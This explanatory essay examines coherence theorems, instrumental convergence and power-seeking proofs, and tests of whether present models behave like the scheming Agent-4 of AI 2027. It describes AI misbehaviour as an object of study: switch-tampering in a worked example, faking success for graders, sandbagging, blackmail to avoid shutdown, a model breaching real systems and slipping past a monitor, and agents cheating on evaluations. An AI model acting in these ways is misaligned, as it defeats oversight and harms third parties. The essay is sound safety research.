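The usual reason for obeying the axioms is that an agent that breaks them can lose something and get nothing in return. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It owns A, and will pay a penny to swap what it has for something it prefers. A trader offers it C, and it pays a penny to swap. It pays another penny to exchange C for B, and another to exchange B for A. It now owns A again but is three pennies poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle. No set of utilities can describe this agent, because A would need a higher number than B, B than C, and C than A.

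An agent can lose in this way even without a dishonest trader. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* gives an example from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in which someone prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. Acting on these preferences, this person would waste a lot of money on taxis from each city to the next, only to return to where they started.

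*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) also gives an example that doesn't involve circular preferences. Suppose a hospital administrator, whose only goal is to save as many lives as possible, spends $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three. He could have bought the machine instead, saved two more lives and had $900,000 left. To avoid mistakes like this, he has to spend as if each life had the same price, at least when the options are small compared with his budget. An observer could work out that price from his decisions, even if he never thinks of one himself and finds the idea offensive.

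### Yudkowsky's coherence argument

Yudkowsky used examples like these to argue that a superintelligence would look like an expected-utility maximiser. His argument has four steps:

1. If no set of utilities and probabilities fits an agent's choices, the agent will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off in some way it cares about and better off in none.
2. A capable agent avoids dominated strategies when it can recognise them.
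3. A superintelligence would recognise every such mistake that people could.
4. It would therefore look to people like an expected-utility maximiser.

In the third step, Yudkowsky accepts that perfect consistency is usually impossible, because comparing every option would take too much computation. But if a superintelligence still makes mistakes that are too subtle for us to see, we can't use them to predict what it will do, so our best model is one in which it makes none.

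These steps don't imply that the AI is dangerous. A maximiser's only goal might be to help people, so the argument needs a further reason to expect conflict.

### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

In his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro imagined an AI that has goals and can change its own program. Conflicting preferences would waste its resources, so it would combine them into a single utility function. It would then protect that function, because a later version with different goals would do less to achieve its current ones. It would also try to acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

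Bostrom generalised the argument into the thesis of instrumental convergence in a 2012 paper and in *Superintelligence*. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists his five examples of aims that would help achieve a wide range of final goals: self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and gaining resources.

For example, suppose an AI gives a finished task a utility of 1 and an unfinished one a utility of 0. It has a 90% chance of success if it keeps running. If people switch it off, the chance falls to 20%, because someone else may finish the task. The AI expects a 30% chance that they will switch it off, but could tamper with the switch and cut that to 10%. Its expected utilities are:

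leave the switch alone: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

tamper with the switch: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83

The AI tampers with the switch, whatever the task is. It doesn't need to fear death or dislike people.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If so, we cannot rely on a very intelligent machine to realise that some goals are not worth pursuing. It might understand perfectly why people object to its plans and still carry them out, because it can understand an objection without caring about it.

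The thesis concerns only which combinations are possible, so developers might still reliably give their AIs good goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains that the full argument therefore needs two more premises. The first is that developers will find it hard to be sure, before they release an AI, that they have removed any tendency to seek power. The second is that a power-seeking AI with superhuman abilities could cause a catastrophe.

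### Every agent maximises something

Rohin Shah, later the lead author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, attacked the coherence argument in a 2018 essay, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. He pointed out that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a be the agent's next action. We can then define:

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

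We can describe any agent as an expected-utility maximiser by choosing a utility function that gives the highest score to whatever the agent does. This description fits even a robot that only twitches, which won't gather resources or resist being switched off. We therefore can't infer anything about what an AI will do from knowing only that it maximises some utility function.

This also weakens the money-pump argument. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) mentions a traveller who pays to fly out and then pays again to fly home. They end up where they started with less money, but they are happy because they wanted the trip. Similarly, an agent that pays to go from A to C to B and back to A may value the sequence itself. We can rule this out by requiring the agent to care only about the state of the world at a given moment, but many ordinary preferences,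 such as wanting to keep a promise or win a game fairly, depend on how a state came about.

Shah argued only that intelligence by itself doesn't imply goals. He expected an AI built around an explicit utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because its designers could only write down a fairly simple function. A chess program's function can be as short as "1 for a win, 0 for a loss" and still explain a great many moves, whereas Shah's function for the twitching robot is as long as a list of all its twitches. He also noted that Omohundro had assumed that an AI has goals, so Omohundro's paper couldn't show that it would have them.

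### How training might produce goals

Some defenders accept Shah's logic but think he draws too much from it. Ronny Fernandez calls it technically sound in his *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts essay, describes the connection as a pressure. If an AI has even a weak tendency to pursue goals and can alter itself, it will achieve those goals better if it removes inconsistencies that interfere with them, so it may gradually become more single-minded. This pressure would not apply to the twitching robot, because it has no goals. Nobody has measured how strong the pressure would be on an AI between these two extremes.

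A stronger reply is that training AI on long tasks may select goal-directed agents, whether or not any theorem requires it. Suppose developers reward a model for completing week-long software projects. Training will reinforce planning ahead, keeping track of the remaining work and recovering from setbacks, because these help the model score well. If a model forgets its objective or undoes its own work, it will score badly and training will change it, even though someone could still write down a utility function for its behaviour.

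This reply is persuasive about part of what the scenario writers expect. Companies have strong commercial reasons to train AI on long tasks, and METR's growing time horizons show that they are succeeding, at least where a computer can check the results. But such training rewards an AI for pursuing its current task, and an AI can work hard on each task without having a goal beyond it. Agent-4 has aims that stay the same across all its tasks, and developers could get good software without producing such aims.

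### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Thornley rejects the first step of Yudkowsky's argument. Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems" as showing that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy. Thornley went through the theorems they cite and found none that proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which show that someone with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets that together guarantee a loss, apply to beliefs but not to preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

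Thornley thinks an advanced AI might safely violate the completeness axiom. Suppose someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. But they may still have no preference between the album and the egg plus a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It violates completeness, so no utility function can represent the person's preferences.

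A gap seems to leave the person open to a money pump. Let A be the egg, B the album, and A− the egg minus a dollar. The person owns A. A trader offers to swap it for B, and they may accept because they don't prefer A to B. The trader then offers to swap B for A−, and they may accept again because they don't prefer B to A−. If they make both trades, they have paid a dollar to get their own egg back.

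Thornley's solution is a rule against choosing any option that is worse than one you have already turned down. The person turned down A when they took B, and A− is worse than A, so they refuse the trader's second offer and keep the album. Refusing doesn't go against their preferences, because they never preferred A− to B. Thornley shows that if an agent has transitive strict preferences, knows what trades are coming and can think ahead, the rule protects it from every money pump of this kind and never forces it to act against its preferences.

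In a comment on the post, Shah accepted that no theorem derives expected-utility maximisation from avoiding dominated strategies alone. But he thought it unfair to call leaving out the other assumptions an error, because people rarely list every assumption when they describe a theorem in ordinary English, and because critics had already questioned whether an AI must have preferences at all. By the end of the exchange, the remaining disagreement was mostly about wording.

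Under this rule, however, once the person has given up the egg for the album, they act as if they preferred the album to the egg minus a dollar, although they had no such preference before. An agent that has turned down many options might therefore act much like one with complete preferences. Thornley has shown that a capable agent need not be a maximiser, but training could still produce one.

Gaps might even be useful for safety. An AI with a gap between being switched off early and being switched off late might not give up anything to get one instead of the other. The AI in the earlier example tampers with the switch because its utility function puts every possible outcome on a single scale.

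### The power-seeking theorems

Omohundro and Bostrom made their case in words. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to prove part of it. They considered an agent that moves among a finite number of states, like positions in a game, and receives a reward in each. The agent knows the effects of every action and always follows the best possible plan. They defined the power of a state s as:

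power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of (V(s) − R(s))

R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V(s) is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from s. A reward counts γ times as much for each step it is delayed, where γ is between 0 and 1. The average is over many possible sets of rewards, and the fraction in front converts a total into a reward per step. A state therefore has high power if an agent starting there could do well at many different goals.

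Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is switched off for good has a power of 1/2, the average reward of one state. An agent that can settle in either of two states will choose the better one, so its power is 2/3. If it can choose among nine, its power is 9/10.

Turner and colleagues then asked what most goals would lead an agent to do. They took a set of rewards, assigned them to the states in every possible way, and counted how often each outcome was best. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man that has three endings: the player dies to a ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple. The rewards 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways. Death gets the 10 in two of them and a fruit gets it in four, so survival is best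 in two-thirds of the cases. With 99 ways to survive and one way to die, survival would be best in 99% of cases.

Under the general theorem, if the futures open to the agent after one action include a copy of those open after another, the first action is optimal for at least as many of the reassigned rewards. A switched-off agent usually has only one future, so Turner and colleagues conclude that, for most rewards, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will avoid being switched off.

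The proof assumes that the agent sees its whole environment and plans perfectly, and that the two sets of futures match closely. Real AIs don't meet these assumptions. Turner and Tadepalli removed the need for perfect planning. Their result covers any decision-making procedure that someone can redirect from one outcome to others by changing its settings. One of their examples takes a whole number from 1 to 6 as its setting and goes to the ghost only if the number is 1. It survives under the other five settings, so it "tends to seek power" in their sense, even though it doesn't plan or want anything. Because the theorem covers such procedures, it is less informative about what an AI would try to do.

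### Why counting goals may not predict behaviour

The main difficulty, which Turner and colleagues recognised, is that their theorem treats all ways of assigning rewards alike, while developers try to choose good ones. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates this with his own values. He values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more sets of values that favour crime, but hardly makes him more likely to have one of them.

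Thorstad also shows that the number of available futures is easy to change. Suppose engineers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless internal states where the AI counts sheep and can never leave. Dreamland offers more futures than the outside world, so by the same theorem, most reward functions would lead the AI to enter it. If so, engineers have an easy way to make AIs safe. But a sensible AI might treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to behaviour. Either way, the theorem gives little reason to expect a real AI to resist shutdown.

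Another objection concerns how much power an agent would seek. Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often merge: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, tampering with the off switch raises the AI's expected utility by 0.14, but the AI would leave the switch alone if it also cared about not overriding people and counted overriding them as a loss of more than 0.14.

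The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects on related grounds. *The Veto Variable* summarises his argument that goals chosen at random would bias an agent towards certain choices but not guarantee them. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds some tendency to keep options open, but doubts that this would lead an AI to disempower people. A world without people could offer fewer options, because the AI would have fewer agents to deal with.

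### Replies to Thorstad and Gallow

*The Veto Variable* answers Gallow by deriving the incentive to stay in operation without assuming any distribution over goals. But it concedes that an argument showing only the direction of an incentive, not its strength, isn't enough to predict what an agent will do.

Tarsney defends instrumental convergence more fully. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, though he doubts that the coherence arguments prove it must. He measures power by the range of lotteries the agent can bring about. If one position offers every option another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the first, since it can ignore any extra options it doesn't want. If the first position extends the range in every direction, an agent with any goals at all will almost certainly choose it.

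Most real choices open some options and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of power can cover all such cases and still predict what an agent with unknown goals is likely to do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. The table shows the expected utility of each position for two agents that rate every outcome at either 0 or 1.

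| Agent's goals | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Three good outcomes, one bad | 1 | 0.83 |
| One good outcome, three bad | 0.33 | 0.5 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the single bad outcome, and one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the single good one. We can't tell which position gives an agent more power without knowing more about the agents' goals.

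Absolute power is an exception, because an agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty could not do better in any other position, whatever its goals. Near-absolute power would be almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behaviour of an AI with a good chance of complete control. It is much less useful in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and an AI may do better without it. The case for power-seeking in *AI 2027* therefore depends partly on its fast takeoff. If several AIs and governments stayed roughly equal in power, attempting a takeover might not be worth the risk, even for an AI that would prefer to be in control.

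One agent can gain power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want the same toppings and would each accept anyone else's choice, so each of them has complete power over the order. Agents compete for power only when they want different things and won't accept each other's choices, so predicting that an AI will seek power over people assumes that its goals conflict with theirs.

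### Three separate claims

The case for a power-seeking superintelligence often treats as one three claims that need different kinds of support. The first is that agents should be coherent, which is a claim about rationality. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends it in a 2022 book with a money-pump argument for each of the four axioms. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for the three axioms other than completeness assume completeness. Even if all four arguments succeed, they show only that it is irrational to break the axioms, and people break them constantly.

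Another claim is that trained AIs will be coherent. Evidence for this can only come from what training rewards and how models behave. Training on long tasks is a good reason to expect AIs to pursue a task consistently, but a weaker reason to expect one utility function to cover everything an AI does.

The remaining claim is that coherent AIs will seek power. Whether they do depends on their goals, their opportunities and the consequences they would face if they failed. An AI that wanted above all to be switched off could satisfy every axiom and would switch itself off at once. People and governments seek power despite having inconsistent preferences. Agent-4 could do everything it does in *AI 2027* without satisfying the axioms, as long as it had lasting aims that conflicted with its developers' and saw a good chance of success.

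## How the goal-directed agent enters the stories, and how present models compare

*AI 2027*'s authors had to decide which lasting aims to give Agent-4 and how training would produce them.

### The goals that AI 2027 considers

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, lists six kinds of goal that Agent-3 might acquire. Kokotajlo and two co-authors each estimated how likely a goal of each kind was to feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour.

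| What Agent-3 might pursue | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's written principles | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What its developers intended, even where the written principles differ | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| High scores in training | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that usually went with high scores, such as gaining resources | 50% | 80% | 50% |
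| Something else, such as behaving like the AIs in science fiction | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The columns add up to much more than 100% because an AI can have several prominent goals. All three forecasters also gave at least 80% to an "if-else compromise", in which the AI pursues different goals in different situations. For example, it might obey its written principles when they plainly forbid something, and otherwise do whatever earns a high score.

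Kokotajlo uses an experiment with a small neural network to explain how an AI could learn the wrong goal. Researchers trained the network to find cheese in a maze, and always put the cheese near the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the network went past it to the corner. Going to the corner had earned as much reward in training as looking for cheese, so the rewards could not have taught the network which goal its developers wanted. Similarly, if gathering resources helps an AI with most of its training tasks, it may come to pursue resources for their own sake.

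*AI 2027* gives Agent-4 goals of this kind. Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors thought this particular outcome perhaps 10% or 20% likely, but made themselves choose one for the story. The 50% in the table is higher because it covers any goal of this type, including one that an AI holds alongside several others.

The supplement relies much less on the idea of an expected-utility maximiser than the plot does. In Kokotajlo's account, a model first learns to imitate many different authors and characters from the text it reads. Its developers then train it to play one character, a helpful and honest assistant. Long training on difficult tasks distorts the character. "Honest" gradually comes to allow convenient untruths, and gathering resources, which began as a way to help, becomes a goal in itself. Kokotajlo also thinks an advanced AI might pursue consistent goals only in situations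 like those in its training, and act competently but unpredictably elsewhere.

Some of the six possibilities don't require an AI that judges everything by its results. A comment on *What goals will AIs have*, the LessWrong version of the list, notes that the first three also fit an AI guided by virtues. Such an AI might refuse to lie even when a lie would lead to more honesty overall.

### The argument from training

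By 2025, most AI-safety forecasters based their case for expecting misaligned goals on how companies train models, and much less on theorems about rational agents. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) set out an influential version of this argument. She imagined a company that trains one large network on many kinds of hard tasks, from software development to writing novels, and rewards it according to people's ratings.

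Her argument combines three features of this training. People reward what looks good to them, which isn't always what is good. The tasks require long-term planning. The model learns that it is in training and how people judge it.

Suppose a model scores 0 for admitting failure. If it fakes success, it scores 1 when the rater misses the fake and −2 when the rater catches it. If raters catch 20% of fakes, the average score for faking is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so training reinforces faking. If they catch 40%, the average is −0.2, so training discourages it. But a model that can tell which fakes the raters will miss can still gain by faking only those.

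Cotra called this "playing the training game". The model behaves well as long as people can catch and correct it. If it gains enough power to stop them, it could score higher, or pursue any other goals it has, by taking control. Her argument was conditional on the company racing its competitors and taking only basic precautions.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two reasons an AI might play the training game. It might want a high score on its current task, or it might be a "schemer", which wants power later and performs well now so that developers will leave its goals alone and deploy it. A schemer must understand that it is in training, care about what happens after the current task, and expect good performance now to help it gain power later. Agent-4 is a schemer in this sense.

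Carlsmith gave about a 25% chance that the methods of the time would produce schemers if developers used them to train goal-directed AIs that understood their situation. In support, he noted that a great many long-range goals would motivate an AI to do well in training, so training might settle on any of them. But scheming takes extra reasoning that doesn't help with the task, and training tends to remove wasted effort. The weakest step in the argument is still the inference that an AI trained to finish tasks will come to care about what happens after them.

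### Yudkowsky and Soares's book

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, are far more certain in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They also start from training, arguing that companies grow AIs without understanding them, and that rewarding an AI for solving hard problems makes it good at steering towards outcomes. But the outcomes it comes to prefer may have little to do with what its developers wanted. They compare this to evolution, which favoured human ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, yet humans went on to invent sweeteners with no energy in them.

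One of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples is a security test of OpenAI's o1 model. A fault had left the target server switched off, which should have made the test impossible, but o1 found a way to start the server and get the secret from it. They treat such persistence as an early form of wanting something.

They need fewer assumptions about the AI's goal than *AI 2027* does, because almost any strong, lasting preference would give a superintelligence a use for the resources people live on. They also argue that humanity gets only one attempt, since a safety method that works on AIs too weak to take over may fail on the first one that could. Whether it fails depends on how much that AI differs from its predecessors. A reader of *The Problem*, a MIRI essay with a similar argument, thought that three years of work with near-human AIs before superintelligence would cut the chance of a takeover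 to about a third. *AI 2027* allows only a few months for that work.

### Which events need a lasting goal

An AI that pursues a task carelessly could cause some of the events that Kokotajlo and colleagues describe, but others require an AI that keeps the same goal for years.

| Event in *AI 2027* | What the AI must have |
|---|---|
| China steals Agent-2's weights | Nothing, because people decide to do it |
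| Tests suggest that Agent-2 could copy itself and survive outside | The ability, but no wish to use it |
| Agent-3 flatters users and hides its failures | A habit of seeking approval or high scores |
| Agent-4 holds back on alignment research | A goal beyond the current task |
| Agent-4 makes Agent-5 loyal to itself | A goal that its copies share and that it wants its replacement to serve |
| The American and Chinese AIs agree on a joint successor | Goals stable enough to bargain over |
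| The AIs wait until 2030 to kill almost everyone | A goal that stays the same for years |

Building a loyal successor is the most demanding step before the AIs take control. Hundreds of thousands of copies have to want the same thing, or some of them might tell the developers. Agent-4 also has to give a more capable AI the goals it intends, which is a version of the problem its developers failed to solve. According to Lifland, Agent-4 can do this because it already carries out the whole research process. This would be much harder for an AI whose goals changed with the situation, since it would have no single set of goals to pass on.

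A reckless AI that ran a power grid or a weapons system might still kill many people to finish a task. But it would have no reason to cooperate secretly with other AIs, and people who survived the accident could switch it off.

### Characters, habits and inconsistent systems

Other researchers describe trained models without assuming a single lasting goal. The 2022 essay *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer janus, popularised one such description, comparing a language model to a simulator that can produce many characters with different aims. The helpful assistant is one of these characters, and its goals belong to the character rather than the model. If this is right, developers should worry about which character they have trained and what might make the model switch to another. A model might even behave like a treacherous machine because its training data contains so many stories about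 such machines.

Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, and Quintin Pope instead developed shard theory. In their view, reward strengthens whatever led to success in a particular kind of situation, and a trained model is a bundle of the resulting habits. Kokotajlo compares this to a company that normally maximises profit. It might drop everything to help if a disaster struck outside its offices, yet spend nothing on disaster relief the rest of the time, without weighing profit against relief on one scale.

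Another possibility is that a model is inconsistent. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher now at Anthropic, proposed the "hot mess" theory that more intelligent systems tend to behave less as if they were pursuing a single goal.

Researchers can partly test these pictures by changing one thing at a time. An agent with one utility function should make the same trade-offs when researchers reword the choice. If the character matters most, behaviour should change when the model takes on a different role. A bundle of habits should behave consistently across similar situations but not across dissimilar ones. An inconsistent system will vary even when it repeats exactly the same task. One model can fit several of these descriptions, so the tests are mostly evidence about which one dominates in a given kind of work.

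### Tests of consistent preferences

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for utility functions in language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred and fitted a utility to each outcome. The more capable the model, the better the utilities matched its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled preferences formed a cycle like the one in the money pump. The utility these models assigned to a gamble was close to the gamble's expected utility. When they answered open-ended questions, they chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

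The study by Mazeika and colleagues is the best evidence that models come to resemble expected-utility maximisers as they improve, but it mostly measured what models say they prefer in short answers. A consistently written character would also have consistent preferences, and having preferences is different from planning to satisfy them. Their method also made models choose between two options, so it was poorly suited to finding the gaps in preferences that Thornley described.

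Other work has found much less stability. In 2025, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested models' preferences on cultural questions. The answers changed with the format of the question, and a model's agreement with a culture on some issues did not predict its agreement on others. A model can therefore rank outcomes consistently in one format but differently in another. These results favour the accounts in which preferences depend on context, at least for opinions that no developer has deliberately trained.

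### Whether errors repeat

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in the same way each time. They ran each model at least 30 times on most questions and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains after averaging over all the runs, and variance is the error that changes from run to run. The paper calls variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". An AI that always pursues the same wrong goal should have low error-incoherence, because it should keep making the same mistakes.

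For a coding task, they checked which automatic tests a model's program passed. If the model passes a particular test in a fraction p of its runs, the numbers are:

error = 1 − p

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p × (1 − p)

error-incoherence = p

Suppose two models each take ten tests many times. One always passes the same five and fails the other five, so its error-incoherence is 0%. The other passes each test half the time, so its error-incoherence is 50%. Both pass five tests on average.

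Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and safety. Variance accounted for a larger share of a model's error as it reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, but that explains only part of the pattern, because longer attempts at the same question were also less consistent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time it was asked about being disconnected.

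Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Hägele and colleagues' results favour the inconsistent system as a description of ordinary mistakes on long tasks, but they are weaker evidence against an AI like Agent-4. By the formula above, a model that fails a test once in twenty runs has an error-incoherence of 95%, even if it fails on purpose. A schemer would sabotage its work only when it expected to get away with it, so its sabotage could look like noise. A lasting goal can also lead to different actions on different occasions, just as a chess player who always wants to win may vary their openings. Developers can also reduce the inconsistency, which fell when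 the researchers let models reason for longer or combined several answers. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, before most of the recent growth in the length of tasks AI can do.

### Following the grader

If Cotra's argument is right, a model will learn to care what its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, using saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented articles and papers. One copy read that graders reward a certain coding style while OpenAI's leaders prefer the opposite, and the other copy read the reverse.

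They then measured how often each copy used the style. If the first used it in 70% of its programs and the second in 20%, the "grader gap" would be 50 percentage points. This gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, stayed close to zero. In a similar test of honesty, believing that graders rewarded finishing the task at any cost affected the late version's willingness to break a promise far more than the early version's.

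This experiment supports the argument from training more directly than the others do. A fixed habit could not easily explain the result, because the model adapted to preferences it had only just read about. But the measure doesn't distinguish an AI whose goal is a high score from one whose goal is to gain power later, so it can't show whether o3 was a schemer. The experiment also provides little evidence about models that have had safety training.

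### Recklessness in Anthropic's incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. Each model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. It was told it had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left it connected. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside machines installed it.

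Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as a simulation. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly recognised only about 1% as real. More signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention the possibility but barely changed what it did. It gave up the original plan only when a message stated outright that the target was live.

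Anthropic also tried reminding the model which systems it was allowed to touch. The model stopped at once in 90% of re-runs when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. Anthropic suspects that the model carries on because it has already started.

Anthropic found no goals beyond the exercise, no coordination with other AIs and no attempt to conceal what the models had done. These findings fit a strong habit of finishing the task much better than they fit Agent-4. Another incident showed the variation that Hägele and colleagues describe. An internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but it carried on in most re-runs from earlier in the incident. Yudkowsky and Soares could reasonably see in these incidents the persistence they noticed in o1, this time with real victims, but there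 is no sign that it served an aim outside the exercise.

One reason for caution is that Anthropic was judging its own models, though it has given METR access for an independent investigation. Another is that Mythos 5 was not entirely candid. It admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic told it the question was private, compared with 13% otherwise.

A reckless AI can also defeat oversight without planning to. One of Anthropic's AI monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the exercise as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. So getting past a monitor, as Agent-4 does, doesn't prove that an AI intended to.

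The tendency varies a lot between models. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. When training Mythos 5, Anthropic had left out some exercises that teach a model when to stop, partly because it feared they made the model lazy. It now thinks this was a mistake. Retraining an earlier version with more such exercises reduced its biased reasoning. If developers can change the behaviour this way, it probably doesn't come from a goal the model is protecting.

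### Deception and cheating rates

Other tests did find deception. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents in a separate British evaluation deceived people and took unauthorised actions online. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports that it found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. Constantin (2026) adds in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in a set of security tasks cheated and that most would not admit it when asked.

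An AI that lies about a shortcut is protecting its result on the current task, and it doesn't need a lasting goal to do that. Agent-4, by contrast, deceives people about what it wants across all its work. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an AI evaluator's collection, includes 25 cases in which an agent overstepped its authority and deceived someone. In five, the agent took active steps that might have fooled the user even if the user had looked more closely. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs.

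Invented scenarios have produced more dramatic behaviour. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which models blackmailed a user to avoid shutdown, and new ones in which models sabotaged code, helped with fraud or coached whistleblowers. Instrumental convergence predicts blackmail to avoid shutdown, but a model might also do this if it were playing an AI in a thriller. Coaching a whistleblower looks more like a character acting on its principles than an attempt to gain power.

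In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published figures on how often AI agents cheat on ordinary work. The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. In the table, the figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from Faisal, and the others come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

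| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The range within one company suggests that cheating depends heavily on how developers train each model, and that capable agents don't have to cheat often. This fits a learned habit better than a tendency that grows with intelligence. But the averages don't show how consistent the habit is. A model would score 8% if it always cheated in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, or if it cheated 8% of the time in all of them. The first pattern would suggest that the model is a bundle of habits, and the second that it is an inconsistent system.

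A low rate could also mean either that the agent has learned to do the work properly or that it guessed Gray Swan was testing it for cheating. To tell which, researchers would have to change what the agent believes about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3.

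## Personal probabilities, detailed stories and their record

Tests of present models cannot settle how likely an AI like Agent-4 is, but AI-safety forecasters still estimate such probabilities. Larsen's 80% chance that Agent-3 would pursue things like resources was a personal probability, a number that expresses one person's degree of belief in an event, whether or not anyone has ever observed it. He and his co-authors then turned their beliefs into a detailed story. Critics object to both the personal probabilities and the detailed stories, and after five years of such forecasts there is some record of how accurate they have been.

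### Putting a number on a new event

The rationalist blogger Zack Davis explained the habit of assigning personal probabilities in an August 2025 letter to Cade Metz, a journalist who was writing a book about the movement. Metz had said in a podcast that because nobody knows the future, "we can make any claim we want". Davis replied that a probability is more constrained than an ordinary claim. Someone who gives a 70% chance of sun tomorrow has only 30% left for every other kind of weather, and the sun should come out on about seven of every ten days for which they say 70%. Rationalists apply the same reasoning to unprecedented events, such as an AI catastrophe. Davis added that a sceptic who expects a trend to stop is also making an uncertain argument about the future, and so cannot dismiss the other side merely for making one.

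A bet gives a personal probability a practical meaning. If your probability of AGI by 2030 is 40%, you should be willing to pay up to 40 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if AGI arrives by then. This works less well for human extinction because no one would be alive to collect the winnings.

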